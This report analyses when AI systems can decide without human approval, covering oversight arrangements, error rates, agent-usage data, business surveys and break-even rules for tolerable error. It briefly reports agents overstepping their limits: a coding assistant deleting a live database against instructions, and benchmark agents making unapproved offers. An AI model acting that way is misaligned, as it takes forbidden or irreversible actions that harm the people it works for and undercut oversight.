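# Where AI systems can be trusted to decide on their own, and what error rate each use allows

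## What it means for an AI system to decide on its own

An AI system decides on its own when its decision takes effect without a person approving it first. AI systems now drive taxis, renew some prescriptions and change software this way. Managers, doctors and officials who have to judge whether a system can make another kind of decision alone often start from a single accuracy figure, such as being right nine times in ten.

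An error rate alone can't show whether an AI system can be trusted to decide on its own, because that also depends on what the errors are and on who reviews the decisions and when. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps by operating other software. It argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable on its own. A person who reviews an assistant's work before it takes effect can catch some of the failures. Without that review, every failure takes effect.

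### One loan application, four arrangements

Suppose a customer asks her bank for an €8,000 loan. The bank has an AI system that can assess her application, and it can fit the system into the process in four ways.

A bank can use an AI system in loan decisions in four ways. The system can advise, in which case it estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and a loan officer reads the estimate along with her payslips and account history before deciding. Under human approval, the system drafts the decision, such as a refusal, and the bank sends it only once the officer accepts it. Under human monitoring, the refusal goes to the customer at once, while an officer follows the decisions as they come through or checks them later, and can reverse them. In the fourth arrangement, the refusal goes out and no one at the bank reads the file.

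An automated refusal is an autonomous decision whether or not anyone monitors it, because the customer receives it before any employee has accepted it. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, says a human is still in charge of automated lending only if people can override its decisions afterwards. Otherwise, it considers the human out of the loop. The difference between monitored and unmonitored refusals can be small, however, because the power to override them has little value if nobody reviews the files.

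Other scales divide the range more finely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential, and the observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Such scales suit an agent that works for hours on one task, where a person may join in halfway. For a single event such as a loan decision, what matters most is whether a person is involved before or after it takes effect.

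A person can also formally approve a decision without really making it. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a banker who signs a loan decision after software has scored the risk, summarised the evidence and made a single recommendation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar case in 2023. SCHUFA, a private German company, scores how likely people are to pay their debts, and banks use the scores when they decide on loans. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The EU court relied on that finding to treat the score itself as the decision, according to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023).

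Unlike the court, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) classifies driving systems by the role the design gives each party, regardless of what that party actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still counts as the driver. This works for labelling products, but the court's approach is a better guide for someone deciding whether to hand over loan decisions, because an officer who accepts every draft removes no errors. The officer may be short of time or may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it.

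### Autonomy and operating limits

The bank could run the same model in any of the four arrangements, which is why Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only do arithmetic has a great deal if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came to a similar view after studying how people use its agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as "not a fixed property of a model or system" and as also dependent on the product and how users oversee it.

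Skill at hard tasks is also weak evidence of a low error rate. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the capabilities of leading systems "jagged", meaning that the systems do well at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones. For example, a model that answers expert questions in mathematics may still misread a payslip.

A single AI agent can have different amounts of autonomy for different tasks. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, describes Dayos, a software company whose agent receives every internal IT request. About 60% are password resets and similar requests, which the agent resolves without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer later audits a selection of cases. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs,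 the agent looks for the cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it before it takes effect. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos sorted the requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

Dayos was setting operating limits, the stated conditions within which a system may decide. The loan system, for example, might be allowed to decide only on loans of up to €10,000 to existing customers. Limits can also restrict actions, so that an agent may read a customer database but not write to it, or make payments only up to a fixed sum. Engineers working on cars call such limits the operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains this as when and where a driving feature is meant to function.

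The range of conditions in which an AI system is allowed to decide on its own can shrink suddenly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 US operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In November 2026, California banned them from its freeways and the company paused freeway driving everywhere. The taxis remained as autonomous as before on the roads still open to them, which were mainly local roads and minor state highways (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

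A limit also works only if a person or software can tell when a case crosses it. A limit on a sum of money is easy to check, but a limit on where a car may drive is harder, because a lane can be closed partway along a permitted road. Closed freeway lanes were among the problems behind a Waymo recall that same month.

The driverless taxi is a borderline case in another respect, because remote staff assist it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's staff do not watch the cars continuously. They respond when a car sends a request, and the driving software can use or reject their advice. This comes closest to referral, which means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it, and is neither approval nor monitoring. How autonomous the taxi is depends partly on how often it sends these requests. The office of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often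 this happens, and none would give the number (*Remote Back Seat Operators*).

### Rules, classifiers and agents

Three kinds of system could assess the loan, and they go wrong differently. With a fixed rule, the bank might refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income. The rule gives the same result for the same application every time, and its mistakes come from how it was written, such as turning away a retired customer with a small pension and large savings. A trained classifier is a statistical model fitted to thousands of past loans. It produces a score, and the bank picks the cut-off. Nobody wrote down the reasons behind the score, but the bank can test the classifier on old cases with known outcomes because its output is a single number. A language-model agent runs on the kind of AI behind chatbots. It may read the application, look up records and write to the customer,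 and it can take steps that nobody listed in advance. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. An agent may also treat the same case differently on different days. When Rabanser and colleagues ran each test task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off wherever the model allowed it, all 15 models had low consistency, often succeeding on one run and failing on another. Companies also combine these kinds of system, and IMDA describes most business agents as hybrids of fixed rules and some freedom to decide.

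### An error rate needs a unit

An error rate is the number of wrong decisions per stated unit, such as a case, a task or a mile. People can easily leave out the unit and then compare figures that measure very different things, such as one error in ten loan applications, one failure in ten software tasks and one crash per million miles.

An application involves one decision, while a software task can involve hundreds, and an agent may make and fix several mistakes in a task that counts as a success. A mile of city driving involves so many decisions that nobody counts them. Only a few wrong decisions lead to a crash, and sometimes the wrong decision is another driver's.

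Comparing error rates measured in different units requires at least knowing how much each system is used. A bank that handles 200 applications a day with one error in ten sends out 20 wrong answers daily. Waymo reported in February 2026 that its fleet drove over four million miles a week. At an illustrative rate of one crash per million miles, the fleet would have about four crashes a week. These counts still don't measure how much harm each error does, so some industries define their error rates by severity. The US aviation regulator's target, which Rabanser and colleagues quote, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

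A single test can yield several error rates for the same agent. *CoworkerBench* (2026) measures how AI agents handle everyday office work among simulated colleagues. The best agent, Astra 6.2 max, solved 68.2% of the tasks on a single run, an error rate of about 32%. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time, which gives error rates of 16% and 50%.

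The single-run figure applies when a decision takes effect the first time. Achieving the 16% figure requires a checker who can pick the good run out of three. The 50% figure matters to an office that needs the same job done properly three weeks in a row.

### What the one in ten consists of

The loan system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is refusing a customer who would have repaid, and a miss is lending to one who will default. The number of each depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the condition being looked for is present. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 applicants would default, and that the system correctly identifies 90% of defaulters and 90% of good payers.

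| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System refuses | 45 | 95 (false alarms) | 140 |
| System lends | 5 (misses) | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system makes 100 errors in 1,000 applications, the one in ten that the bank expected. Five of these errors are loans that go bad, out of 860 granted. The other 95 are refusals of customers who would have repaid, out of 140 refused, so about two in three refusals are wrong. This share is so high because good payers outnumber defaulters by nineteen to one, which makes a tenth of the good payers a bigger group than all the defaulters.

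If instead 300 of the 1,000 would default, the same system refuses 340 people and is wrong about 70 of them, roughly one in five, though its overall error rate is still one in ten. A system's refusals can therefore be much less reliable for one group of customers than for the group the bank tested it on, even if it is as accurate as before both for customers who would default and for those who would repay.

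The total error rate can also mislead by making a policy that catches no defaulters look better than the AI system. If 50 of 1,000 applicants would default, a bank that lends to everyone makes 50 errors. Its error rate is 5%, half that of the AI system.

Counting errors also doesn't settle whether five unpaid loans are worse than 95 customers turned away needlessly. That depends on severity, which is how much harm one error does, including whether anyone can undo it. The severity of agents' errors varies widely. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most of their failures as benign and a few as catastrophic, so the typical error is a bad guide to the worst one. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure how often an agent breaks a rule, for instance by exposing personal data, separately from how much harm the breaches do. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability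 score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average.

The office test, *CoworkerBench*, has a milder version of the same problem. On 32 tasks, the best agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others. In 16 of those tasks, the agent did something the task prohibited during a failing run, such as making an advertiser an offer that no one had approved. Those failures are worse than unfinished work because someone outside the office may already have acted on what the agent did.

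Which arrangement is adequate also depends on whether an error can be undone. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily be moved, with one that sends emails to outsiders. Human monitoring protects against reversible errors if someone finds them in time. A loan officer who discovers a mistaken refusal the next morning can still offer the customer the loan. If the system has paid €8,000 to a fraudster using her name, the money may be gone by then.

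## How much AI systems decide alone today, and how much was planned

AI systems already take many actions that no person approves first, but most of these seem to be small, reversible steps, and about half are in software work. Companies are more cautious with larger decisions, and in 2026 some became less willing to remove human review. The evidence comes from records of what people do with AI agents and from surveys of business leaders about what their companies allow. The records are better evidence of actual practice because they don't rely on memory or estimates, though Anthropic's records cover only its own models.

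### What usage records show

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single action that an agent takes through other software, such as running a program or sending a message. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the calls seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

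Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the customers' data, so Claude read each call with the surrounding conversation, judged whether a person was involved, and rated the action's risk from 1 to 10. Staff checked Claude's judgements by hand on other data. When Claude judged that nobody was involved, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures may also miss some human involvement, because a customer's employees may review the agent's work later in software that Anthropic can't see.

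Involvement is also broader than approval. Someone who gives an agent new instructions halfway through a job is involved, but hasn't approved each action. The share of actions that humans approve could therefore be much lower than 73%.

The 0.8% is also easy to misread, because it is a share of tool calls, and a tool call is only one step in a job. If an agent reads 199 files and then emails a customer the wrong offer, only 0.5% of its calls were irreversible, but the job still ended in a mistake that can't be undone. Jobs with many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file, also count more in the sample than jobs with few. The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 actions, though some may have been tests. Anthropic couldn't tell, for example, whether the financial trades Claude ordered ever went through.

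People were less involved in harder tasks, where mistakes may be hardest to spot. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as involving a person, but only 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this may be because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and because experienced users may bring the harder tasks.

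Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. The interruptions suggest that some experienced users were watching, but they can't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

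Claude Code users hand over execution decisions much more readily than planning decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each user message led to around ten actions. The study excludes agents that run with no user in the conversation. These agents make up a substantial share of activity and presumably leave people fewer decisions.

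Anthropic has since made autonomous decisions the default for many Claude Code users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would no longer ask the user to approve each action. Instead, a second AI system checks the actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Many users had already stopped reviewing actions. In June, a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off, and users accepted 97% of the requests they did see. That quarter covers all users, so it can't show a trend from the earlier figures for new and experienced users. Large corporate customers kept the old default at first, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

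### What companies allow and what they plan

Between 22% and 77% of companies have or are building AI systems that decide alone, depending on the survey, and much of the spread comes from what each survey counted. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat about changes to live software. Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) counts the kinds of agent that companies are building. Roy (2026), an analyst at S&P Global's 451 Research, looks at automated business decisions more broadly. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) measures how much companies use agents at all, and KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) covers how companies intend to control them.

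| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumb, August 2026 | 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members | Organisations with agents that allow some unreviewed changes to live software | 32%, with 24% building towards it | Technology news and research |
| Dynatrace, November to December 2025 | 919 senior leaders at companies with revenue of at least $100 million | Companies building at least some fully autonomous agents | 77% | Monitoring software |
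| Roy, 2026 | Organisations, number not given | Organisations with fully automated "decision optimisation" | 22% | Market research |
| Deloitte, August to September 2025 | 3,235 leaders in 24 countries | Companies using agents at least moderately | 23%, with 74% expecting to within two years | Consulting |
| KPMG, April to May 2026 | 204 US leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion | Organisations where a person validates agents' outputs but not each action | 52% | Audit and consulting |

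VentureBeat's survey comes closest to asking directly about autonomous decisions. Among respondents whose organisations had autonomous agents, 32% said that certain low-risk agents could already change live software based on automated tests alone. Another 24% were building towards this within a year, while 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future. The first two groups together made up 56%, down from 75% in July. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

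A 19-point fall is very large for one month, and VentureBeat surveyed a separate group of self-selected respondents each time. More of the August group had the final say over AI purchases, but this doesn't explain the fall, because the share also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. The August figure comes from about 118 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of around nine percentage points. Willingness probably did fall among the site's readers, but the 19 points don't measure the change across the whole economy.

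The 77% in the Dynatrace survey combines the 13% of companies that were building only autonomous agents with the 64% that were building both autonomous and supervised ones. A summary on Dynatrace's website also gives the 64%, but says that only 13% of organisations use fully autonomous agents. Someone who sees only the 13% may think that autonomous agents are rare.

The same survey's 69% figure is also easy to misquote, because Dynatrace describes it in two ways. In one place it is the share of agents' decisions that a person verifies, and in another it is the share of respondents whose companies have people verify decisions. The senior leaders who responded could at best guess the share of decisions. Dynatrace also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells monitoring software and its report concludes that companies need better monitoring before they can give agents more autonomy.

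KPMG's surveys are hard to compare because the wording changed. In the third quarter of 2025, KPMG (2025) found that 61% of leaders were "not yet comfortable with autonomous agents" and would require human oversight, up from 45% a quarter earlier. In 2026, the survey option described a person validating an agent's outputs without overseeing each action. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) reported 57% for this option, and the figure fell to 52% the next quarter. KPMG also reported elsewhere that 63% required human validation in early 2026, up from 22% a year before. The apparent fall from 61% to 52% may therefore have little to do with growing trust.

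The newer wording also does not specify when the person validates the output, so it could describe either human approval or monitoring. The question was about managing risk over the following six to twelve months, so the answers describe plans at least as much as current practice.

KPMG reports that by September 2026, 49% of organisations had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not decide alone, up from 43% in the first quarter. The share deploying agents also rose, from 53% to 62% in a single quarter. Companies can expand and restrict their use of agents at the same time, because deploying more agents gives them more reason to set limits.

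The other two surveys are weaker evidence of autonomy than their headline figures suggest. Deloitte asked to what extent companies were using agents, and an agent that drafts letters for an employee to approve would count. The difference between 23% now and 74% in two years is therefore a difference in use, and nobody knows how much of it would involve decisions without approval. Roy's category is broad in another way, because it includes software that reorders stock from a demand forecast. Roy also reports that 36% of enterprises automate financial transactions from end to end, which is more than the 22% with fully automated decision optimisation. The two questions must have covered different uses or different groups of companies.

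### Forecasts and what has happened so far

None of these surveys followed the same companies over time, so they can't show how many fell short of their own plans. In Deloitte's survey from August and September 2025, 25% of respondents said their organisations had put at least 40% of their AI experiments into regular use, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. That period has passed, but Deloitte's next survey covered only American companies and reported different measures, so it doesn't show whether they reached it.

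That newer survey, Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), questioned 501 leaders between April and June 2026. It found that 61% expected most of the agents in use to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Only 15% had large-scale systems in which several agents work together across departments, and many of those systems handled low-risk work that brought little return. Every organisation in the survey was already at least testing agents, so the 61% excludes companies that had decided against them.

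In March 2025, Gartner (2025), a research firm, predicted that AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human help by 2029. About a year later, customer service made up no more than a few percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, but that figure covers only one company's traffic and doesn't measure how many complaints or refund requests agents settle. The leaders in Dynatrace's survey expected people and AI to share routine customer support about equally, which would fall well short of 80%. Testing Gartner's forecast would require counting the issues that agents closed alone, excluding those where the customer gave up or had to call again.

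Gartner (2026) also predicted that at least 80% of governments will use AI agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. This could happen with little real change, because a government that automated one minor type of permit would seem to qualify. A forecast of the share of decisions that agents make alone would be much more useful to an official considering whether to let them decide benefit claims.

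### Why companies hold back

According to Anthropic, models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a deployment overhang. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so users were probably giving longer jobs to models they already had. Among Anthropic staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

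Anthropic also cites an estimate for its model Claude Opus 4.5 by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a success rate of 50%. As Anthropic notes, the five hours are the time a person would need, not the time the model runs, and METR's tests have no real-world consequences. Few managers would hand over work that fails half the time unless they could check the results easily, so they can learn little from the estimate about how long to leave an agent alone.

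Others think companies are right to hold back because the systems are unreliable. The low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured supports this view, as do the uneven capabilities described in the *International AI Safety Report*. In VentureBeat's survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test systems before release had seen at least one system pass its tests and then fail customers.

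Business leaders' trust in AI is low, too. Roy reports that only 17% of enterprises fully trust the predictions of their own AI systems, down from a quarter in 2023, and 70% of the leaders in Deloitte's American survey didn't feel able to trust and govern agents. These figures measure trust, not error rates, and trust fell between 2023 and 2026 even though models improved a great deal. Companies may have discovered failures once they used the systems for real work, or started to judge them on harder tasks.

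Some obstacles would remain even if a model never made a mistake. Roy names European rules that require human oversight of high-impact decisions, and the need for staff who can connect AI to a company's existing systems. In Deloitte's American survey, 72% of leaders said they lacked unified, accessible data, and 67% called integration too costly and complex. The bank's loan system can't decide on an application if the customer's income records are in a database it can't open. KPMG likewise found that data was the most common difficulty in deploying agents, at 58%. Consulting firms have an interest in such answers, since they sell help with these problems. The categories also overlap, because a leader who names security or compliance as a barrier may mainly be worried about the consequences of an agent's mistakes.

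All three explanations can be true of different decisions, and the surveys can't separate them because they record reasons, not results. Suppose the bank's system is wrong on one application in ten, and loan officers must approve each draft decision. If there is an overhang, the officers correct few of those errors, and the bank could stop requiring their approval without making many more wrong decisions. If unreliability justifies the caution, the officers catch many of the errors, which would otherwise get through. If the law or the bank's old databases are the obstacle, the approval requirement would remain even if the error rate fell to one in a thousand.

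The bank could measure how an officer's review affects errors by randomly sending the system's decisions on small loans either to an officer or straight to the customer, then comparing how often the final decisions in each group were wrong. It could judge the law's effect by comparing branches that use the same system in countries with different rules.

Anthropic ran a similar test for programming. It hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same ones. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing.

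Results from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. An AI model graded the harm, and users weren't randomly assigned to the two settings, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm in ordinary use.

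These results are good evidence that routine human approval adds little protection in this kind of work. They are weaker evidence of an overhang, because a second AI system was still checking the agents, and they may not be safe without that check.

Software may also be a poor guide to other fields. Anthropic points out that programmers can test code by running it and review it before release, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Easy checking could explain why so much agent activity is in software, because it lets people discover that an agent is better than they thought, or because it lets them use an unreliable agent safely. To tell these explanations apart, companies would have to publish error rates for the same kind of decision before and after they removed human approval, and give their reasons whenever they brought it back.

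## Setting the highest error rate a decision can bear

A bank or hospital that knows how often an AI system is wrong still has to decide what error rate it can accept. The tolerable error rate is the highest rate at which letting the system decide is still better than the alternative. The alternative is usually a person, who also makes mistakes and often costs more, so the tolerable error rate is rarely zero.

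### The break-even rule

Suppose that an error costs L, whoever makes it, and that people err at rate h. This rate is the human baseline, the error rate of the people who make the same decisions now, under their real working conditions. Suppose also that a human decision costs c more than a machine's. If the machine errs at rate a, its errors cost a × L per decision on average. People's errors cost h × L, and their work costs an extra c. The machine is the better choice when

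a × L < h × L + c

Dividing by L gives the break-even rule that the decision can be handed over when a is below h + c/L. The machine can err more often than people do, as long as the savings exceed the losses from the extra errors.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) derives a more general version, in which an organisation should move a task to an AI system when the system's cost plus its weighted risks is lower than the person's. The risks of using people include errors, absence and turnover, and those of using AI include breaking rules and losing reputation. The model also spreads the fixed cost of an AI system over all its uses, so c is larger for a company with a million such decisions a year than for one with a thousand. The researchers did not test this theoretical model on real companies.

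The figures below are invented, and they apply the rule to a system that is wrong one time in ten.

| Decision | Human error rate (h) | Extra cost of a person (c) | Cost of an error (L) | Tolerable error rate | Does one in ten pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop refund | 2% | $5 | $40 | 14.5% | Yes |
| Choice of drug | 1% | $30 | $20,000 | 1.15% | No |
| Choice of drug, with less accurate doctors | 10% | $30 | $20,000 | 10.15% | Just |

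Over 1,000 refunds, the machine makes 100 errors, which cost $4,000. Employees make only 20, which cost $800, but their work costs $5,000 more than the machine's. The shop saves $1,800 by using the machine, even though it makes five times as many errors.

Over 1,000 drug choices, the machine's 100 errors cost $2 million, while the doctors' ten errors and extra pay cost $230,000, so the hospital should keep the doctors. If the doctors were wrong 10% of the time, the same machine would pass, even though it would be just as dangerous to patients. It would pass by only 1.5 errors per 1,000 prescriptions, a difference the hospital would struggle to confirm with a test.

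The allowance c/L shrinks as the stakes rise, from 0.15 percentage points when an error costs $20,000 to 0.0015 points when it costs $2 million. The limit therefore falls towards the human baseline, but no lower. (If the machine costs more than a person, c is negative and the limit starts below the baseline, but higher stakes then raise it towards the baseline.) High stakes alone don't justify the common feeling that some decisions are too important to leave to a machine that makes mistakes, because a doctor's mistake does just as much harm. Anyone who wants the machine to be better than the doctor needs a further argument.

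One such argument is that a doctor advised by the AI system may be a better alternative than an unaided doctor. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this choice. It assumes that people give too much weight to advice based on evidence they already have, in effect counting that evidence twice. If the doctor and the system know mostly the same things, the advice adds little and the double counting does harm, so the system should decide alone as soon as it is better than the doctor. If their knowledge overlaps only moderately, the advised doctor does better than the unaided one, so the system has to beat the advised doctor. In the drug example, if advised doctors erred at 0.6% and still cost $30 more, the limit would fall from 1.15% to 0.75%.

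The limit can apply to only some of the cases the organisation receives. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), it applies only to the answers the system releases, and people handle the rest.

### How often people are wrong

The rule needs a real figure for h, and published figures depend heavily on what the researchers counted as an error.

*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reports diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 patients, or 15%, at five Swiss hospitals. An error meant a missed opportunity to make the right diagnosis in time, so a correct diagnosis that came two days late could count. Two specialists read patient records in random order until they had found at least 50 patients with an error. Of the 52 patients, 43 came to some harm, including five who came to major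 harm, which covers death, permanent disability and life-threatening events.

The two specialists often disagreed. Working separately, they both saw an error in only 18 patients, and they settled the disputed cases in meetings with senior colleagues. If only those 18 counted, the error rate would be about 5%. When errors are very harmful, a diagnostic system that is wrong 10% of the time is acceptable if the baseline is 15%, but not if it is 5%. The hospital therefore has to judge the system's diagnoses by the same definition of error and procedure it uses for its doctors'.

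Figures for prescribing vary even more. Avery (2012), in *Investigating the prevalence and causes of prescribing errors in general practice*, examined 6,048 prescription items for 1,777 patients. About one item in 20 had a prescribing or monitoring error, and one in 550 had a severe one. In *The impact of a prescription review and prescriber feedback system*, pharmacists found errors in 2,055 of 4,280 prescriptions from primary care clinics, or 48%. The pharmacists may have counted more kinds of error, and a prescription can list several items, each of which can be wrong, so doctors at those clinics were probably not ten times as careless.

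The error rate and the cost of an error must also refer to the same errors. A loss of $20,000 fits a severe prescribing error, so the matching baseline is Avery's one in 550, or about 0.18%, which gives a limit of about 0.33%. A hospital that used the one in 20 instead would get a limit of 5.15% and could approve a machine that makes severe errors nearly 30 times as often as doctors do.

Fingerprint examiners wrongly rule out a match (a false negative) far more often than they wrongly declare one (a false positive). The US National Institute of Justice reports that in a 2011 study by the FBI and the nonprofit Noblis, examiners had a false negative rate of 7.5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Their caution about declaring a match makes sense, because a false match can send an innocent person to prison. A police laboratory would therefore need a separate limit for each kind of error. A machine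 with a 4% rate for both would miss fewer matches than the examiners, but it would wrongly declare a match 40 times as often.

National estimates are a poor substitute for a local baseline. A US government report suggested that emergency departments may misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients a year. According to *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, the report extrapolated that figure from four small studies, all from outside the United States. A hospital would learn more by having reviewers judge a sample of its own decisions.

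### When nobody else can decide

Sometimes there is no person to compare the machine with. A remote clinic may have no doctor, so if the machine doesn't act, nothing happens. If a share p of the machine's actions are wrong, acting is better on average than doing nothing when the harm from a wrong action is less than (1 − p)/p times the benefit of a right one. At an error rate of one in ten, the harm can be up to nine times the benefit. At one in 100, it can be up to 99 times the benefit, and at one in two, it can only equal the benefit.

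Medicine has had an equivalent rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer published their threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that a doctor who can get no more information should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%, which means tolerating one wrong treatment in ten.

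Doctors already reason this way without the formula. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill so quickly that doctors may treat it even when it isn't very likely. But they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before they give chemotherapy.

The p in this rule is the share of actions that are wrong, which can be much higher than the overall error rate, as in the loan example. Suppose the same figures apply to malaria, and 50 of every 1,000 patients with a fever have it. The machine then treats 140 of the 1,000, including 95 who don't have malaria. Treating them all is worthwhile only if an unnecessary course of tablets does less than about half as much harm as a necessary one does good. Malaria tablets might well pass that test, but chemotherapy with the same figures would not. The five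 patients whose malaria the machine misses are no worse off than if the clinic had done nothing.

Doctors have not widely adopted the threshold model, partly because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones they use. Djulbegovic and his co-authors suggest one reason is that the original model didn't explicitly include the decision-maker's own values. If a patient minds a harm from treatment twice as much as an equal harm from the disease, the nine in the example falls to four and a half.

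The clinic should also check that doing nothing really is the alternative. If a doctor arrives at eight the next morning, the alternative is to wait for her. The break-even rule then applies again, with the harm of the delay added to the cost of the human decision.

### Whether machines should have to beat people

One argument for a stricter limit is that a machine can repeat the same error on a large scale. A doctor who misremembers a dose harms only her own patients, but a model that gets the dose wrong can harm patients at every clinic that uses it. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* that three Waymo cars drove into the same freeway construction closure on 5 November 2026. Waymo had already made changes after similar incidents in May.

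A given error rate produces the same number of errors whether they are identical or all different. Identical errors do more harm when losses grow faster than the number of errors, as when one hospital has to treat 40 poisoned patients in a night. They also do more harm when nobody notices the pattern. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) counts the time an error goes undetected as part of the cost of checking.

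Suppose a system writes 1,000 prescriptions a day and always gets the dose wrong for the two patients in 1,000 who have a certain kidney disorder. This adds only 0.2 percentage points to its error rate. If pharmacists notice after 30 days, 60 patients have had the wrong dose, but if they notice after three days, only six have. The risk of repeated errors is therefore mainly a reason to limit how many cases the system decides before someone checks the results. A single correction can also fix identical errors everywhere, though Waymo's changes after May show that a correction can fail.

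Another argument is that some errors can't be undone. This makes L larger for people's errors as well as the machine's, so on its own it only brings the limit down to the human baseline. It justifies a stricter limit than that if the machine's errors are worse than people's. Rabanser and colleagues describe two imaginary file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

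The break-even rule can account for this by using separate costs for human and machine errors. The limit becomes the average cost of people's errors per decision plus their extra pay per decision, divided by the cost of one machine error. In the drug example, people's errors cost an average of $200 per decision and their extra pay is $30. If a machine error cost $40,000 instead of $20,000, the limit would be 230/40,000, or about 0.6%, which is below the doctors' 1%. If a machine error cost $10,000, half as much as a doctor's error, the limit would be 2.3%.

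Irreversible harm is also a reason for caution when the error rate is uncertain. If a shop overestimates the accuracy of its refund system, it can later repay the customers it wrongly refused. But a hospital can't undo a death caused by its prescribing system, so it has good reason to demand a safety margin, which can shrink as the evidence improves.

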